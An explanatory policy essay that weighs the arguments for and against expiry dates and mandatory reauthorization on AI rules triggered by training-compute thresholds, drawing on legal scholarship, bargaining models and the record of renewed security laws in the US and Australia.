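# Sunset clauses and mandatory reauthorization for compute-triggered AI rules

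## What compute-triggered rules are and how a law can be made to expire

Compute-triggered rules are AI laws and regulations that apply only above a set amount of computing power. A company that trains a model with more than that amount may have to report to a government, test the model for dangers or guard it against theft. Some of these rules apply to large data centres or to cloud companies that rent out computing power. Lawmakers chose these triggers to regulate a handful of very large developers and leave everyone else alone. But computing power gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that covers five companies when a law passes may cover fifty later. One possible remedy is to write an expiry date into the law, so that it ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. This may or may not keep the rules limited to the few developers lawmakers had in mind.

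### Why lawmakers count computation

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. During training, a computer processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

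A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. Several American rules set it at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

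Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them well ahead, so they know before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. Cloud providers already meter chip-hours for billing, so an outsider has a way to check the total without seeing how the model works. Tests of what a model can do offer neither advantage. They can't be run until the model exists, evaluators have no standard method, and a developer can train a model to score well or badly on a known test.

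Models that use more compute also cost more to train. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP model and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP model, counting only the final training run and assuming cheap chip rental. A threshold in that range spares universities and most start-ups without an explicit exemption.

Training compute is more loosely connected to danger. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, following regular patterns known as scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those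 models would then determine which precautions the developer must take.

Critics doubt that the filter will keep working. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, point to distillation, in which a developer gets strong capabilities with a fraction of the computation by training one model on another's outputs. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that developers can raise a model's abilities by letting it run longer on each problem, which training compute does not measure. These are good reasons to expect any fixed threshold to become outdated. They are weaker reasons to doubt that an easily measured filter is useful, and Heim and Koessler themselves want regulators to update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

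Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different sets of models if they count computation differently. The European Union's AI Act counts the main training run, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Heim and Koessler would count the main run alone, since fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and many downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

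### Reporting, safety duties and customer checks

Three kinds of rule rely on these thresholds. Reporting rules make developers tell a government what they are doing. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training plans and safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required reports on very large computing clusters, defined by a separate threshold in operations per second.

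Safety rules further require developers to address the risks. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the model's provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

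Customer-identification rules place the duty on the compute supplier. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Training compute was a possible test of whether a model counted as large.

### The day after the deadline

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, defines temporary laws as statutes with a clause, called a sunset clause, that ends legal authority on a specified future date. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes these clauses, which belong to a single statute, from general sunset laws, which put a whole class of agencies or programmes on a timetable for termination. In the American states, the interval is typically four to twelve years, according to Baugus and Bose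 (2015), and legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct a review before the vote on renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* treats the review and the threat of termination as the two halves of the design. A sunset clause in an ordinary statute may provide for termination without requiring a review.

Reauthorization is the vote that keeps an expiring law in force. Legislators can use it to rewrite the law, or they can pass a clean extension, which changes only the expiry date. If the date passes without a vote, the law lapses. In December 2023, for example, Congress gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American surveillance power, a short extension to April 2024. Congress then renewed it in the early hours of the morning after it expired, as Lauenroth (2025) recounts in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National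 Security Legislation*.

People often confuse sunsets with two other tools lawmakers use to keep a rule current. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether the law's definition of a frontier model still reflects the state of the technology. A delegated power lets a regulator change the threshold without new legislation. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's 10^25 figure this way.

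The simplest way to tell these devices apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts. For example, a hypothetical 2027 law might require developers to report their safety tests for any model above 10^26 FLOP, and the law itself might have a deadline of December 31, 2030.

| What the law contains | The law on January 1, 2031, if nobody has acted |
|---|---|
| A sunset clause | The reporting duty has ended |
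| A review clause | The duty continues at 10^26 FLOP, and a review is overdue |
| A delegated power to change the threshold by the deadline | The duty continues at 10^26 FLOP |
| No deadline of any kind | The duty continues at 10^26 FLOP |

Only a sunset clause changes what happens when the legislature does nothing. Lauenroth describes this as reversing the usual presumption that a law continues unless someone stops it, so that the law ends unless someone renews it. Legislatures find it easier to do nothing than to act, which puts the side that needs a majority at a disadvantage. A sunset clause shifts that disadvantage from the rule's opponents to its supporters.

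A review clause leaves the law in force by default. The European Court of Auditors, in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, examined 34 EU laws from 2014 to 2016 and found review clauses in 32 of them, though the clauses were often unclear about what kind of review they required. The European Commission regularly sent its finished reviews to the Parliament and the Council, which seldom responded to the Commission directly. A review can still help by giving evidence to people who may want to act on it, but it cannot make them act.

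Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe a law that sunsets as one that ceases and reverts "to prior legal arrangements". Those arrangements are the reversion point. For the imaginary reporting law, the reversion point is no duty to report. But an expiry date can also apply to a clause that limits regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes a federal provision that would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models and that "sunsets three years post-enactment". If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their power to regulate, and developers could face more rules than before.

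The same summary lists transparency and audit duties for large AI developers and gives no expiry date for them. In July 2026, House members introduced a stand-alone bill with audit and transparency duties from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A reader told that an AI bill "has a sunset" therefore still needs to know which clause expires and what takes its place.

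### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who want narrow compute rules can mean different things. A rule can be narrow in coverage, applying to few developers, models or facilities. It can be narrow in powers, for example by letting the government demand a short report but not block a release. It can also be narrow in time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats several of these limits as separate safeguards. It suggests that statutes restrict the types of control a government can impose, the information regulators can request and the entities the rules cover, and it also recommends a review at least once a year.

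The distinction matters because a rule's coverage can grow while its powers stay the same. Suppose five companies had models above 10^26 FLOP when the imaginary law passed, and four years later thirty do. The law now covers six times as many companies, though the legislature has not changed its text and its powers are as narrow as before.

Falling prices alone could bring many more companies over a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost under $18 million in a little over four years, which many more companies could afford. The number of models above lower thresholds has already grown. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP when it was published, up from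 two in 2017.

The reverse can also happen, with coverage shrinking while the regulator's powers grow. A legislature might raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, which would exempt most of the thirty companies, and in the same bill allow the regulator to forbid the release of any model still above the threshold. The rule would then be narrower for the small AI companies it no longer covers, but more restrictive for the large ones it still does.

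If a compute threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper, the rule reaches more companies over time. A clean extension, which changes only the expiration date, then renews a broader rule than the one originally passed. Legislators would have to change the text to keep the coverage constant, though they may think of a clean extension as the cautious choice.

A sunset clause directly determines only how long a law lasts. It can affect the law's coverage or powers only through what legislators do as the expiry date approaches, or through what they were willing to enact because the law would expire. Underhill and Ayres suggest that sunset clauses affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises they need to pass a bill, which could favour either a modest rule or a sweeping one.

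The disagreement over expiry dates for compute rules is largely about how legislators would behave when they enact a rule and when it comes up for renewal. Supporters think a forced vote would make governments justify each rule afresh, and would end or trim any rule that had spread beyond its original targets. Sceptics think expiry dates help governments widen their powers, because legislators can attach additions to a renewal bill that has to pass by a deadline, and because a promise of expiry makes a strong power easier to enact. Others would make the rules permanent and have a regulator adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

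## The case for expiry dates on compute rules

Supporters of expiry dates make two main arguments. The first is that a deadline gives legislators an occasion to use what they have learned since the last vote. The second is that a deadline shifts the work of building a majority from those who want to end a rule to those who want to keep it. Both arguments are much older than AI, and Thomas Jefferson made the second in 1789.

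### Jefferson, Madison and Lowi

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he estimated the length of a generation as the time it takes for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. This came to 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years.

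Jefferson argued that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Later generations have the power to repeal laws they dislike, but he wrote that this "is not an equivalent", because the people can't all assemble, factions and bribery corrupt their representatives, and every proposal faces checks in the legislature. These obstacles can keep a bad law in force even if most people would like it gone.

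Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that any obstacles that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to renew, so a good law could lapse because its supporters failed to act in time. He expected violent struggles as each deadline approached, since most property rights depended on statutes. He preferred to treat people's silence about an existing law as consent to it.

Madison was objecting to expiry dates on all laws, though. In the First Congress he successfully proposed one for the Impost Act, a revenue law, as Gersen recounts. Elbridge Gerry, another member, argued that without it the president or a single house of Congress could block a repeal. A compute rule is more like the Impost Act than like the whole law of property, because nobody would lose title to their property if a reporting duty for AI developers lapsed. Madison's worry that a useful law might lapse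 by accident still applies.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed that government agencies end on a schedule unless the legislature renewed them. Lowi thought legislatures had lost control of the agencies they created. In a 1979 passage that Gersen quotes, he described sunset laws, which many American states were then passing, as a way to face up to "the absence of real legislative power". Legislators who let a regulator set a compute threshold might have the same concern, and an expiry date would bring the regulator's choices back to them.

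### What lawmakers gain from voting twice

Gersen built these ideas into a systematic theory. Legislators who vote on renewal know what they knew the first time, plus what has happened since. If they use that knowledge, they are more likely to choose a good policy than legislators who vote only once. The gain depends on how likely the first decision was to be wrong. If it was probably right, legislators learn little from a second vote, which takes up time and gives opponents a chance to kill a good law.

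Legislators are quite likely to get a compute threshold wrong, because compute is a crude proxy for danger and any fixed number soon goes out of date.

Gersen thinks early mistakes are especially common with newly recognised risks. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so a recent disaster can make them overestimate it and press politicians to act. Some scholars would respond by slowing legislators down, but Gersen argues that politicians often can't resist this pressure, and sometimes shouldn't, since the public may have underestimated the danger before. A temporary law lets politicians act now and put off the long-term commitment.

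Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, and a legislature responds within weeks by requiring safety tests for every model above 10^25 FLOP. If the rule expired after three years, legislators could protect the public immediately and review the rule once the alarm had faded. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the instinct to legislate on new technology is usually stronger than the justification for it. For someone who agrees, an expiry date is a second-best option when a legislature is going to act anyway.

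Repeated votes may also make companies more honest. AI developers know more than legislators about what their models can do and how much a rule costs them. They may only need to persuade legislators once if the law is permanent, but if it expires they will have to come back, and legislators can punish those who misled them. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors often provide money in stages so that they can abandon a disappointing project.

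The burden-shifting argument relies on Gersen's point that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law. A deadline also forces the subject onto the agenda. According to a study Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

Suppose a compute rule covered five companies when it passed and now covers thirty. If the rule is permanent, the twenty-five newly covered companies must find a sponsor for a higher threshold, get a hearing and win votes in both chambers. One unfriendly committee chair can stop them, and nobody has to explain why the rule should cover them. If the rule is about to expire, a chair who does nothing lets it end, so its supporters have to defend it.

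An expiry date also changes how much companies will spend on lobbying for a rule. A large developer might welcome expensive safety duties that its smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose this advantage is worth *v* a year, and the developer values each year's advantage at a fraction δ of the previous year's. In Gersen's model, a permanent rule that nobody repeals is worth *v*/(1 − δ), or 10*v* if δ is 0.9. A four-year rule that nobody renews is worth *v*(1 + δ + δ² + δ³), or about 3.4*v*. The real difference is smaller because legislators may renew the temporary rule or repeal the permanent one. Gersen also warns that temporary laws, being cheaper to lobby for, may attract interest groups that couldn't afford to lobby for permanent ones.

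### A threshold nobody has to defend

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, faced a version of this argument over a model bill that used 10^26 FLOP in its definition of a frontier model. A critic argued that if every model eventually exceeded that number, there would be no reason to scrutinize them all forever, since nobody knew that dangerous abilities began there. The critic also warned that if developers learned to train the most capable models with less compute, the law might first cover many models it wasn't meant for and later cover none at all.

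The Center replied that its bill already let the administrator change the thresholds by regulation, which was the kind of power the critic had wanted the executive branch to have. Neither side asked for an expiry date. But a supporter of sunsets could point out that the thresholds would stay the same if the administrator did nothing.

Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives an example of a rule outlasting the conditions it was written for. American regulations require long-haul truck drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop. This makes little sense for a truck with no driver, but when Frazier wrote, regulators had not yet approved warning lights as an alternative, and some unions wanted to keep the rule. Frazier recommends sunset clauses for AI laws partly to prevent outdated rules from staying in force.

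Expiry does much less to address the critic's fear that dangerous models will slip under the threshold, because letting the rule lapse would remove whatever coverage was left. Legislators would have to use the renewal vote to lower the threshold or add another test, and either change would broaden the rule. The learning argument supports broadening a rule as much as trimming it, so people who want expiry dates to keep rules narrow are also betting that what legislators learn will favor narrower rules.

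Supporters disagree about how long a rule should last. In *Issa's Plan to Hold Back the Flood of Internet Regulation* (2012), Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, proposed that every new technology law expire 18 months to two years after enactment. He took the idea from Moore's Law, the observation that processing power doubles roughly every 18 months. Congress could re-enact a law it still thought sensible, but for no more than two years. It would also reopen existing technology laws and repeal any it couldn't justify. The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act draft would last only a little longer, at three years.

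Thierer's two-year timetable suits compute thresholds fairly well. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a $70 million training run would cost about $36 million after two years, so legislators would vote again when the cost had roughly halved. But Thierer's main aim was to "slow the flow of red tape", which is a reason to want fewer rules of every kind. Someone who thinks the largest developers need close supervision could accept his point about ageing laws and still find two years too short.

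Ranchordás (2016), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, is more interested in making better rules than in having fewer. Ranchordás recommends experimental regulations, which apply for a limited time on a small scale and end with an evaluation. Regulators can then keep what works and change the rest. Another option is a sunrise clause, which delays a rule until certain conditions hold. A legislature could use one to postpone a compute-triggered duty until the regulator had hired enough technical staff.

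Two features of compute rules make this approach harder to use. A rule that covers only five companies leaves little room for a small-scale trial. Also, in *The Innovation State* (2015), a short statement of the same position, Ranchordás favours experimenting for the sake of innovation when regulators doubt which rules are best, but not when the doubt concerns risks to public health or safety. Compute thresholds involve both kinds of doubt, so Ranchordás's argument supports experimenting with the threshold or the reporting form more than it supports letting safety duties lapse while the danger is still uncertain.

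Developers may also object that they can't plan around a law that might expire. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), also by Ranchordás, suggests that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. That answer is reasonable for a duty companies can drop easily, such as filing a report, but less convincing for one that requires years of investment in security.

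### What has to go right by the deadline

The learning argument assumes that useful evidence will exist when the rule comes up for renewal. A government that receives reports should be able to count the companies above the threshold and ask them what compliance costs. It will have more trouble finding out whether the rule has prevented any harm. The disasters these rules are meant to prevent are rare, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the rule works.

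*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) recommends designing temporary rules with methods from field experiments. For a compute rule, comparing models just above the threshold with models just below it would be unreliable, because developers know a model's training compute in advance. Those most eager to avoid the rule can stop just short of the threshold, so the two groups may differ in more than whether the rule applies to them.

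The expiry date can distort the evidence too. Gersen warns that companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a law to end. A developer might decline to build a proper testing team for a duty that expires in 2030, and legislators might then conclude that the duty achieved little. Gersen thinks temporary laws work better when the missing knowledge comes from outside, such as from scientific research. This makes them better suited to learning how compute relates to danger than how well companies respond to safety duties.

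If the term is very short, legislators could be debating renewal before a rule has properly taken effect. Frazier notes that California's privacy agency fell behind on its statutory deadlines for writing rules, and an AI regulator could do the same under Thierer's two-year limit. Past sunset laws are little help in predicting whether evidence about compute thresholds will arrive in time, and the compute rules themselves date only from 2023 or later. Governments have already promised some threshold reviews, and whether they finish them should give an early indication.

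Even good evidence has no effect if legislators ignore it. Gersen describes a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, which Congress renewed despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it substantially rewrote the Superfund pollution law when renewing it in 1986. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

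Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in Israel's first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Most of those in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that they almost never do. But the study challenges the link between temporary laws and better regulation, so an expiry date can end a law without legislators having learned much. Some laws expire because the problem they addressed has gone away, so a high expiry rate doesn't prove that legislators are removing bad rules.

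The burden may not shift as far as supporters hope, either. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Israelis whether to allow physical force in terrorism interrogations. Respondents were more willing to approve the policy if it was already in place, though the researchers told them nothing about whether it had worked. Legislators might treat an AI reporting duty differently from how the public judges a security power. Still, a rule up for renewal seems to have an advantage over a new proposal. Frazier would counter this by writing renewal criteria into the law and having independent researchers, such as university AI law centres, judge whether the rule meets them. Renewal records can show whether laws with reviews like these change more than laws without them.

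The position also assumes that legislators can't avoid the choice by passing a clean extension. Gersen found that they sometimes do, renewing programmes by changing only the expiry date.

An expiry date gives legislators who want to loosen a rule bargaining power only if they are willing to let it lapse. Suppose 100 legislators are deciding whether to renew the rule that now covers thirty companies. Forty want to keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, thirty-five want to raise it to 10^27, and twenty-five want no rule at all. The forty need eleven more votes, which the thirty-five could withhold to demand a higher threshold. But if the thirty-five would rather have a rule that is too broad than none, the forty can wait until the last day, propose extending the rule unchanged, and expect the thirty-five to accept.

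Legislators' willingness to let a rule lapse probably depends on how dangerous the lapse looks, so security laws are a useful comparison for AI safety duties. If legislators have won real cuts to surveillance powers by threatening to let them expire, they might do the same with a compute rule. But if they have usually accepted clean extensions to avoid a gap, the burden-shifting argument is much weaker for the strictest compute rules than for a simple reporting duty.

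## The case that renewal deadlines help governments widen their powers

Legislators who would accept a clean extension to keep the rules from lapsing may also accept a renewal bill that gives the government more power than it had before. How much more depends on who writes the bill and what happens if it fails.

### What a drafter gets from a deadline

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this kind of bargaining, the agenda-setter model, in 1978. In their model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. The worse the fallback looks to voters, the more the official can ask for.

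The same reasoning applies to a law that is about to expire. Suppose a single number measures the scope of a compute rule, based on how many companies it covers and how much it requires of them. At 0 there is no rule. At 1 the largest developers report their safety tests, at 2 the government also tests their models before release, and at 3 it can block a release. The median legislator, whose vote decides whether a bill gets a majority, wants 1 and dislikes a rule that is too broad as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount. The law expires tonight, a lapse would reduce the scope to 0, and nobody has time to amend the renewal bill.

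The median legislator wants a rule at 1, and a lapse would leave policy at 0, so they will accept any bill from 0 to 2 because it is no further from what they want than a lapse. A drafter who wants 3 can't get it, but can write a bill at 2 and narrowly win the vote. The government then gets to test models before release, even though a majority would have preferred to keep requiring only reports.

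If the law were permanent and already at 1, the same drafter would gain nothing, because the median legislator would already have the rule they wanted and would vote against any change.

The deadline would also help a drafter who wants a weaker rule. If they want 0.5, perhaps a report every two years instead of every year, they could propose it, and the median legislator would prefer it to a lapse. If the law were permanent at 1, this drafter would lose too. So a sunset clause strengthens whoever writes the renewal bill, whether they want a stronger rule or a weaker one.

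In general, if the median legislator wants *m* and the fallback is *q*, they will accept anything within |*m* − *q*| of *m*. The table applies this to four fallbacks, with *m* equal to 1.

| If no bill passes | The median accepts | A drafter who wants 3 gets | A drafter who wants 0.5 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law lapses to 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The law stays at 1 | Only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The law stays in force, but its scope has grown to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
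| The law shrinks to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A fixed compute threshold could easily produce the 1.6 case, as more companies cross it each year. The median legislator would then welcome a cut, so a drafter who wants 0.5 doesn't need a deadline to get it. A drafter who wants 3 and controls what comes to a vote can keep the rule at 1.6 by proposing nothing. If the rule were expiring, though, that drafter could get 2, making a rule that had already spread too far even broader. People who expect a sunset to trim such a rule are assuming that the drafter will want to trim it.

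*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011), a critique of temporary laws that draws heavily on American tax policy, gives an example of a bad fallback. Suppose Congress repeals the estate tax for 2010 only, after which the old law returns and exempts just the first $1 million of an estate. Late in the year, most members decide that a $3.5 million exemption would be best. If procedural obstacles block that bill, they get the $1 million exemption, which they like even less than full repeal. A drafter who wanted to keep the full repeal could therefore offer to extend it and expect to win.

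The drafter's advantage disappears if legislators can amend the bill, because the median legislator would change the 2 back to a 1. It also disappears if they can pass a clean extension first and argue about changes later. A legislature could reduce the advantage when it writes the law by making the rule shrink at the deadline instead of expire. With a fallback of 0.8, the drafter who wants 3 gets only 1.2.

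### Attachments, secrets and blame

The model has one bill on one subject. Real legislatures also have must-pass bills, which members feel they can't reject, and members add unrelated measures to them. Kysar describes how the constant need to renew expiring tax breaks gives members of Congress a bill to attach their own tax proposals to. Kysar counts this partly in favour of sunsets, since it lets a later Congress pursue its own priorities. In Texas in 2017, a dispute over unrelated bills held up the bill to keep the state medical board in existence.

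Legislators can also attach a renewal to an unrelated must-pass bill. In 2009 Congress extended expiring PATRIOT Act surveillance powers in a defense appropriations bill, according to Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?*. A member who objected to the surveillance would have had to vote against military funding. If Congress renewed a compute rule the same way, few members would base their votes on the compute threshold.

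Legislators may also not know what they are agreeing to. The median legislator in the model can tell a 1 from a 2, but in security policy the agency that wants the power also holds most of the evidence about it. JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006) describes a surveillance program that the Bush administration had disclosed only to selected members of Congress. Nancy Pelosi had written a letter objecting to it, but said she couldn't show the letter to her constituents unless the administration declassified it. A compute rule could raise a similar difficulty, because developers' reports may contain trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities. Legislators might have to rely on the agency's judgment of whether the reports had been useful.

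Lawfare points out that deadlines also lead Congress to review intelligence programs more closely and help its members learn about them. That would reduce the agency's advantage somewhat, although the agency would still give many of the briefings.

Fear of blame increases the drafter's power further. A legislator who lets a security power lapse could be blamed for the next attack, but is unlikely to be blamed as much for renewing a power that turns out to be useless. First Branch Forecast's *Sunsetting the Politics of Terror* (2015) says that Congress repeatedly renewed PATRIOT Act powers under great pressure from hardliners and in "contrived circumstances that undermined reform". In the worked example, if a lapse feels as bad to the median legislator as a score of −1, they would accept anything up to 3, so the drafter who wants the power to block releases would get that power in full.

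Kysar's main political worry is repeated lobbying. Politicians can threaten to repeal a permanent law, but expiry is a more believable threat, so interest groups have more reason to follow the issue and make campaign contributions as the date approaches. A member of Congress, asked why temporary tax breaks weren't permanent, answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar also quotes a lobbyist who would tell clients that even a six-month extension of their tax break was unlikely, then get them a year and be hired again.

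Kysar thinks frequent contact with companies may lead legislators to serve the companies' interests regardless of the evidence, which directly challenges Gersen's idea that companies will be more honest if they have to keep coming back. When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked for another extension and an improved credit.

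Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax law but too broad as a case against temporary laws in general. Kysar makes some allowance for this by applying a weaker presumption against sunsets to emergency and experimental laws. A compute rule has elements of both. It also usually burdens the companies it covers, so most of them wouldn't pay to have it renewed the way they would for a tax break.

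### Powers that pass because they will expire

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013) worries at least as much about the original vote on a law as about its renewal. Berman examined the expiry dates that Congress put on counterterrorism laws after September 11, 2001, and found that they had not led to the serious re-evaluation legislators expected. Legislators had wrongly assumed that the world would look different by the time the laws expired, and had underestimated how much the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

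Berman's paradox is that legislators who insist on an expiry date because they worry that a law is excessive make that law easier to enact. If the later review corrects nothing, the expiry date has helped to entrench the mistake it was supposed to fix. A clean extension, which adds nothing to the text, would be enough to entrench it.

In 2003, for example, Australia's parliament allowed the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to get warrants to question people who were not suspected of any crime, and to detain them for up to seven days. According to *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016), the government won the opposition's support only by adding a three-year sunset clause. The opposition leader called it a "test run". Parliament had already used lengthy debate and committee scrutiny, not the sunset clause, to remove some of the harshest parts of the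 bill, which would originally have applied to children as young as ten.

At the first deadline, in 2006, a parliamentary committee recommended renewing the powers for five years, but Parliament renewed them for ten. In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent official who monitored Australia's security laws, concluded that nobody had shown any situation in which detention was necessary. Walker thought the questioning power was effective and made nine recommendations for improving it, six of which would have restricted it. By 2016 Parliament had adopted only one of those six, which took away an officer's power to kill someone fleeing custody in certain circumstances. It had adopted two of the other three, including one that removed the requirement to use questioning only as a last resort.

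This record supports Berman's argument quite well. The sunset clause won votes for the law, the reviews took place, and Parliament mostly ignored the advice to restrict the power. But this is only one law, and when McGarrity, Gulati and Williams studied how well such clauses had worked in Australia, they found only two federal anti-terrorism laws that had them (*Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, 2013).

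Without the sunset clause, the 2003 bill might have failed, or the government might have dropped more of its provisions to get it passed. The government might also have waited for the next attack and passed the bill unchanged. Underhill and Ayres cite research finding that American bills with sunset clauses pass more often, but legislators may add the clauses to bills already close to passing.

In an experiment, Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid recipients, with or without a sunset clause. The clause did not increase support overall. It made liberals more willing to support conservative laws and more confident that a future Congress would change the law if it failed, but it did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal laws. Legislators voting on security laws may respond differently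 from voters reading about health policy, but the result suggests that an expiry date wins over only some opponents.

### Whether expansions cluster at deadlines

A government with a majority can widen a permanent law at any time, sometimes without a vote. Congress's 2001 authorization for the use of military force had no expiry date, and later presidents applied it to groups that did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth argues that a sunset clause would have produced a narrower authorization over time.

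Both sides can therefore point to powers that grew, but their claims imply different timing. Expansions should cluster in renewal bills if deadlines help governments widen their powers, but should follow attacks and scandals, regardless of expiry dates, if governments mostly respond to events.

Most of the Australian evidence suggests that events, rather than renewal deadlines, led the government to widen its powers. Hardy and Williams (2022), in *Two Decades of Australian Counterterrorism Laws*, count 55 federal counterterrorism laws in the decade after September 11. The government passed 48 of them between 2002 and 2007, or one every 6.7 weeks, mainly in response to September 11 and the bombings in Bali and London. McGarrity and colleagues found sunset clauses in only two federal laws, so the government didn't need a deadline to keep legislating. Hardy and Williams also say that Parliament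 routinely renewed powers that were due to expire, despite repeated calls to repeal or amend them. This is evidence that sunset clauses failed to narrow powers, but it doesn't show that they widened them.

The history of ASIO's questioning power is more mixed. Hawke, an Australian member of parliament, lists extensions in 2006, 2014, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025 in the speech *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*. The 2014 extension came well before the powers were due to expire, and the government justified it by citing the growing threat from Iraq and Syria. In 2020 Parliament ended detention but extended questioning beyond terrorism to espionage and foreign interference.

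In 2025 the government introduced one bill to extend the power and a separate bill to widen it and remove the sunset clause. According to a committee report from the Parliament of Australia, the first bill passed in September 2025 and moved the expiry date to March 2027. Legislators could then consider the second bill knowing that rejecting it would leave the existing power in force for many months.

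The Senate passed the second bill on August 20, 2026, according to The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026). Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) reports that the power was wider afterwards but still not permanent. The government got its expansion without the threat of an immediate lapse, which is evidence that it didn't need one. But the coming deadline had put the subject on the agenda, and without it the government might not have proposed an expansion that year.

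American surveillance law provides better examples of changes made in renewal bills. The 2006 renewal of the PATRIOT Act added some safeguards, and the 2024 renewal of Section 702 widened the definition of the companies that must help the government. The agenda-setter model would predict changes in both directions.

Even if expansions clearly cluster around renewal deadlines, the deadlines may not have increased the total number. An agency that knows a renewal is coming in 2030 may save up its requests, putting the same expansions in one bill instead of four. To show an increase, a researcher would need to compare the expiring power with a similar permanent one over the same years. The researcher would also need to count cuts, since a renewal that adds one power and removes two could otherwise look like an expansion.

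They would also need a baseline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* (2008) argues that a renewal should usually be compared with the expiring law, because negotiators treat that law as their starting point. Comparing the renewal with the older law that would return after a lapse can give the opposite answer. In the worked example, a renewal at 0.5 is narrower than the expiring rule at 1 but broader than no rule.

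Compute rules make the comparison harder because their coverage can change between votes. If a rule covers five companies when it passes and thirty when it expires, a renewal bill that raises the threshold so that only fifteen are covered would halve the rule's current coverage, but the rule would still cover three times as many companies as it did when legislators first approved it.

### Who would write the renewal of a compute rule

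In the United States, members of Congress introduce bills, but agencies and companies often supply the wording. For a compute rule, the most likely sources are Commerce Department officials, security agencies and the largest AI developers, and these groups would probably have different aims.

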